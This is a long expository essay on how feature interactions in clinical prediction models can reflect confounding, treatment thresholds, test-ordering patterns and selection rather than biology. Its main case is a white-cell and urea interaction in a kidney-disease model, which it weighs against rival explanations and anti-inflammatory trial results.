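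A prediction model with hundreds of features has the same problem for many thousands of feature pairs, so a plot of its strongest interactions can mislead in the same way as a Table 2. Each pair needs its own set of adjustment variables, which must not include anything that either feature affects. The right set for white cells and urea may be wrong for urea and sodium, but the model uses the same features for every pair. Including a variable that a feature affects can also shift the feature's interactions to that variable. If smoking harms the kidneys only by raising blood pressure, and high blood pressure does more harm in older people, a model with all three features will show an interaction between blood pressure and age but none between smoking and age.

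### The asthma rule

Treatment is an especially important hidden cause in hospital records, because doctors choose it in response to the same measurements that the model uses. In the best-known example, a mid-1990s project tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. One of its methods produced readable rules, including one that patients with asthma had a lower risk of death. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that hospitals usually sent patients with asthma and pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. If hospitals had used the rule to send asthmatic patients home, those patients would have lost the intensive care that lowered their risk.

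The project's neural networks predicted deaths more accurately than its other models, but the researchers decided not to use them on patients. They knew how to correct the asthma error but could not tell what similar errors the networks contained. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a GA2M on 14,199 patients from the project, 10.9% of whom had died. The model also assigned lower risk to patients with asthma, as well as to those with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that the latter two groups also received earlier or more intensive care.

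This explanation is convincing but untested, because Caruana and colleagues do not compare asthmatic patients who went to intensive care with those who did not. People with asthma might also go to hospital sooner when they have trouble breathing, which would lower their risk too. Under either explanation, asthma itself would not be protective.

The model also included ten of the 1,035 possible pairs of features, which raised the AUC only from 0.854 to 0.857. Three of the five pairs that Caruana and colleagues plotted combine urea with another feature (breathing rate, glucose or sodium). They do not interpret these three, but they explain that the dataset recorded urea as 0 when nobody had measured it or when staff assumed it was normal. Most patients had a 0, and the model gave them a lower risk, probably because doctors seldom ordered the test for patients who looked well. Where urea is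 0, the three interactions therefore reflect a doctor's decision not to test rather than a measured urea level. Heart rate was recorded in a similar way, with a 0 for 91% of patients and no values between 40 and 120, the range that includes nearly all healthy people.

Caruana and colleagues present readable models as a solution because an expert can see a wrong curve and delete or redraw it. This worked for asthma because doctors know that asthma does not protect against pneumonia. Few doctors have firm expectations about how urea and sodium should interact, so an equally misleading interaction surface might look like a discovery.

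### Treatments that start at a threshold

Doctors often start a treatment when a test result crosses a round number. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) looked for signs of this in models made of single-feature curves. Without treatment, the risk of death should rise smoothly as a test result gets worse. If doctors strictly follow a threshold that is too high, the risk rises until the threshold and then drops suddenly. If they follow it loosely, the risk falls gradually instead, leaving a hump in the curve.

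Lengerich and colleagues found such humps in the records of an American intensive care unit. The risk of death rose as sodium went above the healthy range but fell again beyond 150 milliequivalents per litre, where doctors gave more water and electrolytes. Patients above 155 had a lower risk than patients at 145, the top of the healthy range. Creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, showed a similar pattern. In the most recent data, which cover 76,540 hospital stays, the risk was highest between 3 and 5 milligrams per decilitre and lower above that. Use of continuous dialysis, which filters the blood around the clock, rose sharply at 3 and again at 6.

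They also examined pneumonia data from 78 hospitals. The risk of death again fell above a creatinine of 5, and a history of asthma was associated with 20% lower odds of death. Both papers use pneumonia data from the same 1990s project, so the asthma result does not independently confirm the earlier finding.

Those data also showed an interaction between urea and sex. In men, the risk associated with urea rose steeply and then levelled off at around 40 milligrams per decilitre, while in women it rose continuously from 30 to 50. Lengerich and colleagues suggest that this happened because doctors followed a treatment threshold more strictly for men. The treatment records they used to check their other explanations came from intensive care, so they do not show whether this one is right. It is still a reasonable alternative to the idea that urea harms men and women differently.

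A treatment that doctors start because of one test can change what another test predicts. Suppose high creatinine adds 10 percentage points to the risk of death and high potassium adds 20, with no interaction. Doctors then give dialysis to everyone with high creatinine and nobody else. Dialysis removes potassium from the blood, so for these patients a high potassium result no longer adds risk.

| | Potassium normal | Potassium high |
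|---|---|---|
| Creatinine normal | 10% | 30% |
| Creatinine high, without dialysis | 20% | 40% |
| Creatinine high, with dialysis | 20% | 20% |

Without dialysis, the interaction is zero (40 − 20 − 30 + 10). With dialysis, it is −20 points (20 − 20 − 30 + 10), and changing the scale cannot remove it. A plot of the model would suggest that kidney failure protects people from potassium.

The interaction is causal in a narrow sense. If a laboratory error gave a patient a high creatinine result, the doctors would start dialysis, and the patient's potassium would become less dangerous. But the interaction reflects the hospital's treatment rule rather than the patient's biology, and it would disappear in a hospital that did not offer dialysis. Adding dialysis to the model as a feature would not help, because every patient with high creatinine received it, so the data contain no untreated patients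 for the middle row of the table. If doctors followed the rule less strictly, some of these patients would go untreated, but the doctors would probably have reasons for not treating them.

### When ordering a test predicts the outcome

Even before the result is known, a test order shows that a doctor thought the patient might need the test. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 272 kinds of laboratory test using the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of the tests, having had the test was associated with whether the patient was alive three years later, after adjustment for age, sex and race. For most of these, patients who had the test were less likely to be alive, but for 22 they were more likely to be. Many of those 22, such as cholesterol tests, are part of routine check-ups.

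Agniel and colleagues then compared each test's result with its timing, meaning the hour, the day of the week and the interval since the previous test. Timing was the better predictor for 118 of the 174 tests for which either kind of information improved the prediction. For example, 85.4% of patients with a normal white-cell count taken at 4 a.m. survived, compared with 91.4% of patients with an abnormally high count taken at 4 p.m. Doctors mostly order blood tests at 4 a.m. for people who are already very ill. The care setting (hospital, emergency department or clinic) explained only part of the pattern.

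Each of these models used only one kind of test. In a model with hundreds of features, the timing of a single test would probably add less, because other features also show how ill the patient is. The interactions would be no safer to interpret, because several features would then carry the same information about what doctors thought.

Doctors' decisions about whom to test can create an interaction between two tests even when the results are random. Suppose that doctors order both tests for the 20% of patients who look ill, and 20% of these patients die. They order neither test for the others, of whom 2% die. Each test comes back high half of the time, by chance. The analyst fills in missing results as normal, as is common. Every patient with at least one high result must have looked ill, so their risk is 20% whether one result is high or both are. Most patients recorded as having two normal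 results were never tested, and the risk in this group is 3.1%. The additive interaction is 20 − 20 − 20 + 3.1, or about −17 points. Someone might interpret this as two alternative routes to the same disease, but a high result only indicates that the patient looked ill enough to be tested.

In this example, the analyst could remove the interaction by adding a feature for whether each patient had the tests. Restricting the study to patients with complete results would also remove it, but in real data that changes who is in the study. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetics. Patients in the fourth class on a standard illness scale had laboratory results on five times as many days as patients in the first, healthiest class. Requiring many tests per patient therefore selects sicker people and can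 introduce the same kind of bias as hospital admission, described above.

Researchers have sometimes mistaken testing patterns for biology. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* describes how blood glucose in critically ill patients seemed to follow a 24-hour cycle, which researchers first attributed to the body's internal clock. Later work showed that at least part of the cycle arose because staff tested sicker patients more often. Some developers now check for this problem. For example, *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* reports how much of its model's performance comes from the pattern of measurements rather than their values. The same check would be useful for any pair of blood tests that appear to interact in a model.

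### Using the artefacts to improve care

Lengerich and colleagues argue that researchers can learn from the confounding behind these patterns without first removing all of it, because a sudden drop in risk at a round number shows where treatment may be starting too late. If dialysis brings the risk of patients with very high creatinine below that of patients with moderately high creatinine, perhaps the second group should receive it too. The body is unlikely to change abruptly at exactly 40 or 150, so a jump at a round number is a good reason to suspect human decisions.

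The creatinine example is the best test of this argument because other researchers have studied both the pattern and the proposed treatment. But there is another explanation for the hump. Muscles produce creatinine, so a patient who has lost a lot of muscle can have a fairly low level even when their kidneys are failing. *The effects of muscle mass and quality on mortality of patients* examined 2,200 people on continuous dialysis and found that those with more muscle were less likely to die. Part of the lower risk at very high creatinine may therefore come from having more muscle, regardless of treatment.

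*Association between predialysis creatinine and mortality in acute kidney injury patients* included only patients who received dialysis. If patients with high creatinine did better only because they were more likely to receive dialysis, the difference should have disappeared in this group. But 44.9% of patients with a creatinine below 4 milligrams per decilitre died within 30 days, compared with 21.9% of the others. After adjustment, the odds of death were still 77% higher in the low-creatinine group. This suggests that access to dialysis is not the whole explanation, but it does not establish that muscle explains the rest. Patients with low creatinine must have had some other reason for starting dialysis, such as a dangerous build-up of fluid, so selection affects this comparison too.

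STARRT-AKI, the largest randomised trial to test whether starting dialysis earlier saves lives, assigned 2,927 critically ill patients with kidney injury to early dialysis or standard care. In standard care, doctors waited for an urgent reason to start or for the injury to persist. *A Bayesian reanalysis of the Standard versus Accelerated Initiation of Renal-Replacement Therapy* estimates a difference in 90-day mortality of 0.13 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −3.3 to 3.4. *Recent developments in acute kidney injury* reports that about 40% of the standard group never needed dialysis, and describes signs that more patients in the early group remained dependent on dialysis.

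Other trials are slightly more compatible with Lengerich and colleagues' suggestion. *Accelerated versus standard initiation of renal replacement therapy for critically ill patients* combined ten trials with 4,753 patients and found no overall difference in deaths. Mortality was lower with early treatment among patients in surgical intensive care and among those who received continuous dialysis, the kind in Lengerich and colleagues' data. These subgroup results are weak evidence because the combined trials showed no overall effect. *Renal Replacement Techniques in Septic Shock* describes a trial of 231 mostly surgical patients at a single hospital that found a clear benefit, and a trial of 620 mostly medical patients that found none.

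None of these trials used a creatinine of 3 as the trigger for dialysis, and STARRT-AKI excluded patients who already had an urgent reason to start it or a compelling reason to wait. The trials therefore do not rule out a benefit for some particular group, but they make it unlikely that simply extending dialysis to patients with moderately high creatinine would lower their risk as much as the curve suggests. The hump correctly drew attention to a treatment decision, but it does not show which decision would have been better. Lengerich and colleagues call for prospective studies before anyone draws a causal conclusion.

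## White cells, urea and the inflammation hypothesis in kidney disease

The interaction between white cells and urea that Lundberg and colleagues connected with inflammation could have come from a hidden illness, the way patients were selected or a treatment rule. How plausible each explanation is depends on who the patients were and what the model predicted.

The data came from the Chronic Renal Insufficiency Cohort (CRIC), which recruited people with chronic kidney disease at seven clinical centres and examined them once a year. Lundberg and colleagues treated 10,745 visits by 3,939 of these people as separate records. For each visit, the model predicted whether the patient would reach end-stage renal disease within four years. At that stage the kidneys work at 10–15% of normal capacity, and the patient needs dialysis or a transplant.

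In their plot, a high white-cell count added more to the predicted risk when urea was also high. To link this to inflammation, the researchers cited recent evidence that inflammation contributes to the loss of kidney function, and noted that the white-cell count is one of the most common clinical tests. They conclude cautiously that inflammation "may interact" with high urea, but the heading above refers to "inflammation effects in chronic kidney disease" without that caution.

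They describe the interaction without giving its size relative to other pairs or a range of uncertainty. They retrained their models on 100 random splits of the data to compare accuracy, and could have used the same runs to check how often the interaction reappeared. They also describe splitting the data by record rather than by patient. Patients averaged 2.7 visits each, so many may have had one visit in the training data and another in the test data. Finding the interaction again in the test data would therefore have been weaker evidence than finding it in new patients.

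The plotted interaction is unlikely to be a known artefact of TreeSHAP, which can assign a false interaction to two correlated features that both raise the risk. That false interaction is negative for patients who are high on both features, but the plotted value was positive.

### What the hypothesis asserts

On a modest reading, inflammation speeds up kidney decline, and high urea only identifies the patients whose decline it speeds up most, as hair colour identified the patients who responded best to a drug in VanderWeele's example. Treating inflammation would help these patients most, but lowering their urea would not help them. On a stronger reading, urea contributes to the damage, perhaps because the waste products that build up in the blood make kidney tissue more vulnerable to immune cells. Lowering urea, for example with a low-protein diet, would then make inflammation less harmful.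 Lundberg and colleagues do not choose between these readings, which would lead to different treatments.

Both readings lead to predictions beyond what the plot shows. Other markers of inflammation, such as CRP and interleukin-6 (IL-6, a protein that immune cells use as a signal), should interact with urea in the same way. A white cell count that stays high for years should matter more than a single high result, and it should come before the faster decline in kidney function. An anti-inflammatory drug should slow that decline, especially in patients with high urea.

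Only the stronger reading gives urea a special role. If it is right, the interaction should weaken when an analyst replaces urea with another measure of filtration, such as creatinine or cystatin C, a blood protein that the kidneys remove. If the interaction stayed the same, urea would probably be just a marker of how badly the kidneys were working.

### Patients who are already close to kidney failure

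Some of Lundberg and colleagues' other results favour that simpler explanation. In the same model, urea seemed to change the contribution of blood pressure as well as that of white cells, so it may simply indicate how advanced the disease is. They also found that the model's explanations varied mainly along two lines, one following creatinine and the other protein in the urine, and that several other important features aligned with these two.

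Advanced disease can create an interaction because the outcome is a threshold that patients either cross or do not. Suppose that patients with high urea are 10 units of filtration away from kidney failure, and patients with normal urea are 25 units away. Over four years, 10% of patients with a normal white-cell count lose between 10 and 25 units, compared with 20% of patients with a high count. These percentages are the same at every level of urea. Another 2% of all patients lose more than 25 units for unrelated reasons. The risks of kidney failure are then:

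| | Normal white cells | High white cells |
|---|---|---|
| Normal urea | 2% | 2% |
| High urea | 12% | 22% |

The additive interaction is 10 percentage points (22 − 12 − 2 + 2), and no change of scale can remove it. Yet a high count goes with the same extra loss of filtration in both urea groups. The interaction arises because only the patients with normal urea have enough filtration left to tolerate that loss.

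An analyst could test this explanation by predicting the yearly change in filtration instead of kidney failure. In the example, the interaction would disappear. Adding a measure of filtration to the model might help less, because the model already included creatinine and still showed the interaction. The training settings may partly explain why. Lundberg and colleagues let the algorithm choose from only 15% of the features at a time. If it drew a new sample for each tree, about 85% of the trees that could split on urea could not split on creatinine, so they often had to use urea as a proxy for creatinine.

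The model's blood-pressure curve shows how hard it is to infer causes from such patterns, even for one feature. The predicted risk starts to rise at a systolic pressure of about 125 mmHg. Lundberg and colleagues mention SPRINT, a trial that randomly assigned patients to a target below 120 or below 140. The lower target reduced cardiovascular disease but did not affect the progression of kidney disease. Long-term follow-up of another study, MDRD, suggested that lower pressure did protect the kidneys. So it remains unsettled whether higher blood pressure causes the rise in risk, although researchers have studied the question directly and doctors know how to lower blood pressure.

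### Conditions that raise both tests

Several common conditions can raise both white cells and urea:

- **Infection** raises the white-cell count, and feverish patients break down protein and drink too little, which raises urea. The count was highest in bacterial infection, with a median of 18 billion cells per litre, when Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable machine learning identifies immune-inflammatory and immunothrombotic biomarkers for myocardial injury*, compared three groups of patients with severe pneumonia. The usual upper limit is about 11.
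- **Steroid drugs** release white cells from the walls of blood vessels into the circulation, and increase the breakdown of protein into urea. They are common in hospital records. Half of the 769 American patients studied by Chen, Yuan and Ma (2026), in *Interpretable gradient boosting machine model for predicting in-hospital mortality*, who had heart injury from sepsis, received them.
- **Dehydration** concentrates the blood and makes the kidneys hold on to urea.
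- **Bleeding in the stomach or upper gut** raises urea because the patient digests the protein in the blood, and the stress of the bleed can raise the white-cell count.

A condition that raises both urea and the white-cell count without harming the kidneys would produce the opposite interaction to the one in the plot. Suppose that 30% of patients have poor filtration, and half of these patients reach kidney failure, compared with 10% of everyone else. Separately, 20% of patients have a temporary condition that raises urea but does no lasting harm. Urea is high in anyone with either problem. The white-cell count is high in 80% of patients with the temporary condition and 20% of those without it.

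| | Normal white cells | High white cells |
|---|---|---|
| Normal urea | 10% | 10% |
| High urea | 45% | 28% |

The interaction is −17 points (28 − 45 − 10 + 10). A high white-cell count makes high urea less worrying because it suggests that the urea has a harmless cause. The interaction in Lundberg and colleagues' plot has the opposite sign, so a harmless bleed or a few days of dehydration cannot explain it.

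The condition would have to damage the kidneys or accompany a disease that does. Severe infection, blood loss and dehydration can injure the kidneys, and some patients never fully recover. Doctors also prescribe steroids for immune diseases that attack the kidneys. A high white-cell count and high urea together might therefore identify patients with such a disease, as the two markers of a hidden illness did in the earlier calculation.

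| Explanation | What would separate it from the inflammation hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Advanced disease | Predict the yearly change in filtration instead of kidney failure; replace urea with cystatin C |
| Infection | Leave out visits close to an infection or a course of antibiotics; count white cells as high only if they were high at two visits in a row |
| Steroid treatment | Add steroid use and the original cause of the kidney disease; repeat the analysis in patients who never took steroids |
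| Dehydration | Add diuretic use and the ratio of urea to creatinine, which rises with dehydration; repeat the blood test once the patient has had enough fluid |
| Gut bleeding | Add recent bleeding and any fall in haemoglobin; leave out visits soon after a bleed |

The steroid analysis also matters because steroids suppress inflammation while raising the white-cell count. A patient who takes steroids may therefore have a high count but less inflammation than a patient with a normal count who does not take them.

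Advanced disease is the most likely of these rival explanations. CRIC examined people at planned yearly visits, and few people attend a routine appointment with a serious infection or a bleeding ulcer. The acute conditions would deserve much more weight in a model built from hospital admissions. Even if advanced disease explains the interaction, inflammation may still play a role. In the threshold example, a high white-cell count is associated with faster loss of filtration, and inflammation might be the reason. But the interaction in that example is not evidence that inflammation and urea interact.

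### Does inflammation speed up kidney decline?

Researchers have better evidence on inflammation than a white-cell count. In 2016, Amdur and colleagues studied participants in CRIC, the cohort that supplied the model's data. They reported that people with higher levels of fibrinogen and tumour necrosis factor, two blood proteins linked to inflammation, lost kidney function faster. This supports a link between inflammation and kidney decline, but failing kidneys clear some inflammatory proteins more slowly and may provoke inflammation themselves, so either could be causing the other.

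Mendelian randomisation can help with this problem by comparing people with and without a gene variant that weakens an inflammatory signal. Because people inherit their variants largely at random and before they develop any disease, the comparison resembles a lifelong trial. Variants that raise CRP do not raise the risk of coronary heart disease, which suggests that CRP is only a marker, whereas variants that weaken the signal from the IL-6 receptor lower the risk. In a genetic analysis described in the review *Anti-Inflammatory Therapies in Acute Coronary Syndromes*, researchers imitated the long-term effects of ziltivekimab, an antibody against IL-6, and concluded that blocking IL-6 would reduce cardiovascular risk. These findings concern the heart and apply to the kidneys only by analogy.

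The first large success for an anti-inflammatory drug was also in heart disease. *Unmet Cardiovascular Risk Beyond LDL-C* describes the CANTOS trial, in which canakinumab reduced cardiovascular events without changing cholesterol in people who had already had a heart attack and whose CRP was at least 2 milligrams per litre. Canakinumab blocks interleukin-1β, which acts upstream of IL-6. Among participants who also had chronic kidney disease, it did not meaningfully change filtration or the amount of protein in the urine.

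*ZEUS-A thunderous null result for IL-6 inhibition* (2026), from the kidney specialists' journal club NephJC, describes a later analysis of CANTOS which found that the cardiovascular benefit was proportional to the IL-6 response. This made IL-6 look like a promising target. But the analysis compared patients by their response to the drug, and randomisation does not make those groups comparable. Patients whose IL-6 fell furthest may have been healthier in other ways.

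Drugs that block IL-6 lower markers of inflammation. *Targeting Inflammation in Chronic Kidney Disease*, a review, reports that in the RESCUE trial of 264 patients with kidney disease, median CRP fell by 77% to 92% within 12 weeks on ziltivekimab, depending on the dose, compared with 4% on placebo. Another antibody, pacibekitug, lowered inflammatory markers in a six-month trial of 143 patients with kidney disease, according to the American College of Cardiology's *TRANQUILITY* (2026). Shortly before the decisive trial's results came out, the College's *IL-6 as a Predictor of CV Risk Assessment* (2026) warned that an effect on a marker does not guarantee fewer heart attacks or strokes.

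*ZEUS* (Campbell, 2026) reports the full results of a trial that assigned 6,376 people to monthly ziltivekimab or placebo. All had cardiovascular disease, kidney disease and a CRP of at least 2 milligrams per litre. Over two years, the drug lowered free IL-6 by 76 percentage points more than placebo, and CRP by 64 percentage points more.

| Outcome over a median of 33 months | Ziltivekimab | Placebo | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
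|---|---|---|---|
| Major cardiovascular events | 17.6% | 17.7% | 0.99 (0.88–1.11) |
| Kidney composite | 20.2% | 19.3% | 1.05 (0.94–1.17) |
| Death from any cause | 16.9% | 17.0% | 0.99 (0.88–1.12) |

The kidney result is the best available evidence on the causal part of the hypothesis, and it is unfavourable. These patients had impaired kidneys and signs of inflammation, and the drug clearly reached its target, but their kidneys did not benefit. Serious infections were more common with ziltivekimab (20.4% against 17.9%), so the drug probably did affect the immune system.

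The result does not rule out a benefit. The kidney composite included cardiovascular death as well as a fall in filtration of more than 40%, kidney failure, and death from kidney disease. If half of the events were cardiovascular deaths and the drug had no effect on them, a reduction of about 12% in the kidney events would still fit the lower end of the interval. ZEUS also tested a drug that blocks only one inflammatory signal. White cells respond to many others, and blocking one of those might work better.

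Campbell reports that Paul Ridker, who led the trial, suggests two explanations for the failure. Drugs may need to act further upstream, or ZEUS may have enrolled the wrong patients. Its patients were about ten years older than those in CANTOS and had more kidney disease, diabetes and heart failure. The investigators add that the genetic evidence is most consistent for the IL-6 receptor, which ziltivekimab does not block. Results from two further trials of ziltivekimab, in heart failure and in acute heart disease, are expected in the first half of 2027, according to the review *Atherosclerosis*. These trials will test whether the choice of patients explains the failure on heart outcomes, but neither was designed to study kidney decline.

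The cohort, genetic and trial results all address whether inflammation matters on average, so they don't test the interaction in the plot, which is about whether inflammation matters more when urea is high. ZEUS could test this if its researchers compared the drug's effect on the kidneys in patients with high and normal urea. An overall result near zero does not rule out a difference between these groups. If patients with high urea had a third of the events, a 15% reduction in their events alone would lower the total by only 5%, which is just inside the interval. ZEUS could not show whether the harm from urea depends on the presence of inflammation, because everyone in the trial had a raised CRP.

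### Why inflammation fits so many findings

The white-cell count rises after infections, injuries, operations, heart attacks and seizures, as well as with smoking and steroid treatment. CRP is no more specific, because the liver makes it partly in response to IL-6 (*Contemporary Management of Acute Coronary Syndromes in the Cardiac Intensive Care Unit*), and many kinds of tissue damage raise IL-6. A model that predicts almost any bad outcome can therefore use these markers to identify seriously ill patients.

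Cheng, Ye and Wei (2026), in *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, studied intensive-care patients with strokes, head injuries, seizures and other brain disorders, and found that urea, like the white-cell count, was higher in those who died. In the database they used to develop their model, the average white-cell count was 14.2 billion per litre among patients who died and 10.8 among survivors, while median urea was 38 milligrams per decilitre among patients who died and 22 among survivors. A second database showed nearly the same differences. These differences do not show that white cells and urea work together to cause strokes.

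The white-cell count can also miss severe inflammation. All of the patients in Chen, Yuan and Ma's American data had sepsis, an extreme response to infection, but their median count was 8.8, well within the normal range, and it was the same among those who died and those who survived. Researchers can therefore credit inflammation if white cells predict an outcome, or say that the count measures inflammation poorly if they don't. Both statements may be true, but the inflammation hypothesis fits either result, so neither result gives it much support.

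Combining several markers in one index makes this easier still. *Association and limited incremental discrimination of the systemic coagulation-inflammation index* (Chen, Abulaiti and colleagues, 2026) examined an index that multiplies the platelet count by fibrinogen and divides the result by the white-cell count. A researcher could explain more severe coronary narrowing in patients with a high index by pointing to platelets and fibrinogen, which promote clotting, or in patients with a low index by pointing to white cells and inflammation. The data roughly fit the second pattern, as each rise of one standard deviation in the logarithm of the index went with 16% lower odds of severe disease. The researchers did not treat this as proof of a mechanism, and cautioned against simply reading a higher index as more inflammation.

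A positive interaction between white cells and urea is only weak evidence for the inflammation hypothesis if it would be almost as likely to appear were the hypothesis false. Suppose someone gives the hypothesis a 20% chance of being true before seeing the kidney model. If it is true, the interaction has a 90% chance of appearing in the model's plot. If it is false, advanced disease and other causes still give the interaction an 80% chance. Seeing the interaction multiplies the odds of the hypothesis, initially 1 to 4, by 90/80, which raises its probability from 20% to 22%.

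Suppose instead that a randomised trial finds that an anti-inflammatory drug slows kidney decline, mainly in patients with high urea. If the chance of this result is 60% when the hypothesis is true and 5% when it is false, the odds of the hypothesis rise twelvefold and its probability reaches 75%. These numbers are invented, but the trial would be stronger evidence than the plot even if the exact values were different. The plot is weak evidence because we would also expect to see it if the rival explanations were true.

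### How recent papers treat the same kind of result

The title of Wang and colleagues' paper says that interpretable machine learning "identifies" immune-inflammatory biomarkers, and they conclude that signatures of inflammation and clotting are closely associated with heart injury and poor outcomes in severe pneumonia. "Associated" is accurate. Their model of heart injury relied on markers of inflammation and clotting, but the five features that contributed most to their model of death were drugs that raise blood pressure, the time blood takes to clot, advanced support for the circulation, age, and low blood oxygen. None of these is a standard marker of inflammation, and two are treatments that doctors give to the sickest patients.

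In a conventional regression, the features independently associated with heart injury were clotting time, creatinine and D-dimer, a fragment of dissolved blood clots. Inflammation can disturb clotting, so the immune explanation is possible. But liver failure and anticoagulant drugs also lengthen clotting time, and creatinine mainly reflects kidney function. With only 287 patients, all seriously ill, it would be hard to separate an inflammatory pathway from the general severity of the pneumonia.

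Cheng and colleagues used much the same tools but declined to draw causal conclusions. They write that the treatments in their model reflect a patient's condition and the doctors' decisions, and that readers should not interpret them as causes of death. They are similarly cautious about a severity score that overlaps with several of the model's other features. The SHAP values of the score and those features depend on one another, so none of them measures an independent effect.

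An explanation based on inflammation also can't show how doctors' decisions affect which patients die. Doctors sometimes withdraw life support from patients who seem unlikely to recover, judging this partly from age and level of consciousness. A model trained on deaths will learn patterns from these decisions as well as from the biology. If doctors also considered signs of widespread illness, white cells and urea could interact in the model because the two together made doctors more likely to stop treatment.

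Chen and colleagues tested whether their inflammatory index improved prediction before discussing what it might mean. Adding it to a model with ordinary clinical features raised the AUC from 0.764 to 0.766, and the 95% interval for the difference included zero. They describe their SHAP analysis, which used 72 patient records, as exploratory. They also could not establish whether staff had drawn the blood before or after treatment, which matters for any inflammatory explanation because a procedure to open a blocked artery can itself raise inflammatory markers.

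All three studies used hospital records, and none intervened on inflammation. Cheng's and Chen's groups stated more plainly which conclusions such records allow, but the studies do not differ in whether they found a mechanism.

### Laboratory pairs that exceed the sum of their parts

*Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, published in November 2026, describes a neural network trained on 2.8 million blood-test results from 3,905 patients with multiple myeloma or ovarian cancer. The model predicts which of 162 complications doctors will newly record within two years. The researchers hid tests from the model, one at a time or in pairs, and measured how far the AUC fell. They report that the strongest pairs "exceeded additive expectation", meaning that hiding both tests lowered the AUC by more than the two separate drops combined, and take this as a sign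 that the model had learned interactions.

This measure can't distinguish two tests that work together from two that duplicate each other. Suppose a model can estimate kidney function from either of two nearly identical tests. Hiding either one lowers the AUC by only 0.01, because the other remains, but hiding both lowers it by 0.08. The joint loss exceeds the sum of the separate losses by 0.06, even though the tests contain nearly the same information.

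The strongest pair for kidney disease consists of two estimates of filtration, both calculated from creatinine and age. Hiding them separately lowered the AUC by 0.043 and 0.039, and hiding them together lowered it by 0.086, 0.004 more than the sum. The researchers recognise that each estimate can partly replace the other. The strongest pair for myelodysplastic syndrome, a bone marrow disorder, has the same problem because it joins haemoglobin with the count of the red cells that carry it.

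Among the top pairs, glucose and age had the largest excess, 0.017, in predicting diabetes. An interaction is more plausible here because the two features don't duplicate each other. But two features can add more accuracy together than separately without interacting, as König and colleagues' exam example showed. The estimate is also based on few cases, since only about 4% of the records in a test set of 390 patients preceded a new diagnosis of diabetes.

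The researchers claim far less about biology than the word "interaction" might suggest. Albumin, a blood protein whose level falls in many serious illnesses, was among the five most useful tests for five of the eight groups of outcomes, and filtration estimates were also useful for several. The researchers attribute this to "shared disease burden", and say that the predictions identify patients at risk "rather than the pathway generating that risk".

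Their results for bacterial infection support this view. Myeloma itself weakens the immune system, whereas in ovarian cancer the treatment is mostly responsible, yet the model predicted infections about equally well in both. It relied mainly on filtration, albumin, haemoglobin and the variation in red-cell size. Hiding the neutrophil count, which measures the white cells that fight bacteria, had no measurable effect. Someone who inferred a mechanism from the model's most useful tests would have started with the kidneys and overlooked the immune system.

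## Age, sex and race as interacting features

Age, sex and race each stand for many things at once, whereas a blood test measures one substance, even if many processes affect its level. Older patients have older arteries, but they also grew up in a different generation, may receive different treatment, and have survived long enough to be measured. Sex is associated with hormones and body size, but also with occupation, smoking habits and medical decisions, such as whether doctors follow a urea threshold as strictly for women as for men. Race in American medical data is usually self-reported, and is related to ancestry but also to income, neighbourhood, discrimination and access to care.

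In the pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues, the risk of death jumped slightly at age 67 and again at 86, possibly for reasons other than ageing itself. They suggest that many patients had retired at around 65, which may have changed their activity, their health insurance and how soon they sought care. Doctors may also have treated patients over 85 differently, though the second jump could be an artefact.

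Researchers disagree about what it means for age, sex or race to have a causal effect. Some hold that an effect has no clear meaning unless someone can describe an intervention that changes the feature, and nobody can make a patient 20 years younger. Others study a component that could change, such as the doctor's belief about the patient's race or the pollution where the patient lives. Changing each component is a different intervention and may have a different effect.

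Effect modification avoids part of this dispute because it requires an intervention only on the treatment. But an interaction between age and sex includes no treatment, so it is unclear which variable's effect is being modified.

### The gap between men and women at 60

Lundberg and colleagues found an interaction between age and sex in a model of deaths in the general American population. NHANES I, a national health survey, examined 23,808 people between 1971 and 1974, and a follow-up study recorded which of them had died by 1992. The model used 79 features from 14,407 of these people, of whom 4,785 had died. Like the kidney model, it used boosted trees, but it predicted the logarithm of a relative death rate.

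Men had a higher predicted risk than women at every age, and the SHAP interaction values showed that the gap was largest at 60. Lundberg and colleagues call it "plausible" that men's higher cardiovascular mortality near that age drives the pattern. This is a reasonable guess, but the model predicted death from any cause, so it can't distinguish heart disease from lung cancer or accidents.

The age in the plot is the age at the survey examination, not at death, so someone examined at 60 could have died at any time in the next two decades. Because the survey examined everyone within a few years, age also identifies a person's generation. The 60-year-olds were born shortly before the First World War, into a generation in which far more men than women smoked. If smoking explains the peak, the peak might appear at an older age in a survey done 20 years later.

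Survival could explain why the gap narrows after 60. Suppose half of all men and half of all women are frail, and frail people die at four times the rate of other people of their sex. Suppose also that men die at twice the rate of women in both groups. At first, the overall death rate is twice as high in men. By the time 60% of the frail women have died, 84% of the frail men have too. Frail people then make up a third of the surviving women but only a fifth of the surviving men, so the overall death rate is only 1.6 times as high in men, even though being male still doubles the death rate among both frail and robust people.

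The peak may also depend on the scale, because a difference between the logarithms of two death rates reflects their ratio. In an invented example, 0.8% of women and 1.6% of men die each year at age 60, and 5% of women and 7.5% of men at age 80. The ratio of men's to women's death rates is lower at 80 (1.5, compared with 2 at 60), but the gap on the additive scale is larger (2.5 percentage points, compared with 0.8).

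Cause-of-death data could directly test the cardiovascular explanation. The total death rate is the sum of the rates for each cause, so analysts can divide the difference between men's and women's rates exactly by cause. Suppose 20 in 1,000 men and 10 in 1,000 women die in a year at age 60, including 12 men and 4 women from cardiovascular disease. Cardiovascular disease then accounts for 8 of the 10 extra deaths per 1,000 men. For cardiovascular disease to explain the peak, the ratio between men's and women's cardiovascular death rates would have to change with age in the same way as the overall ratio, and the ratio for other causes would have to change much less. Even then, the data would not show whether hormones, smoking, work or treatment made men's hearts more vulnerable. Death certificates are also less reliable for old people with several illnesses.

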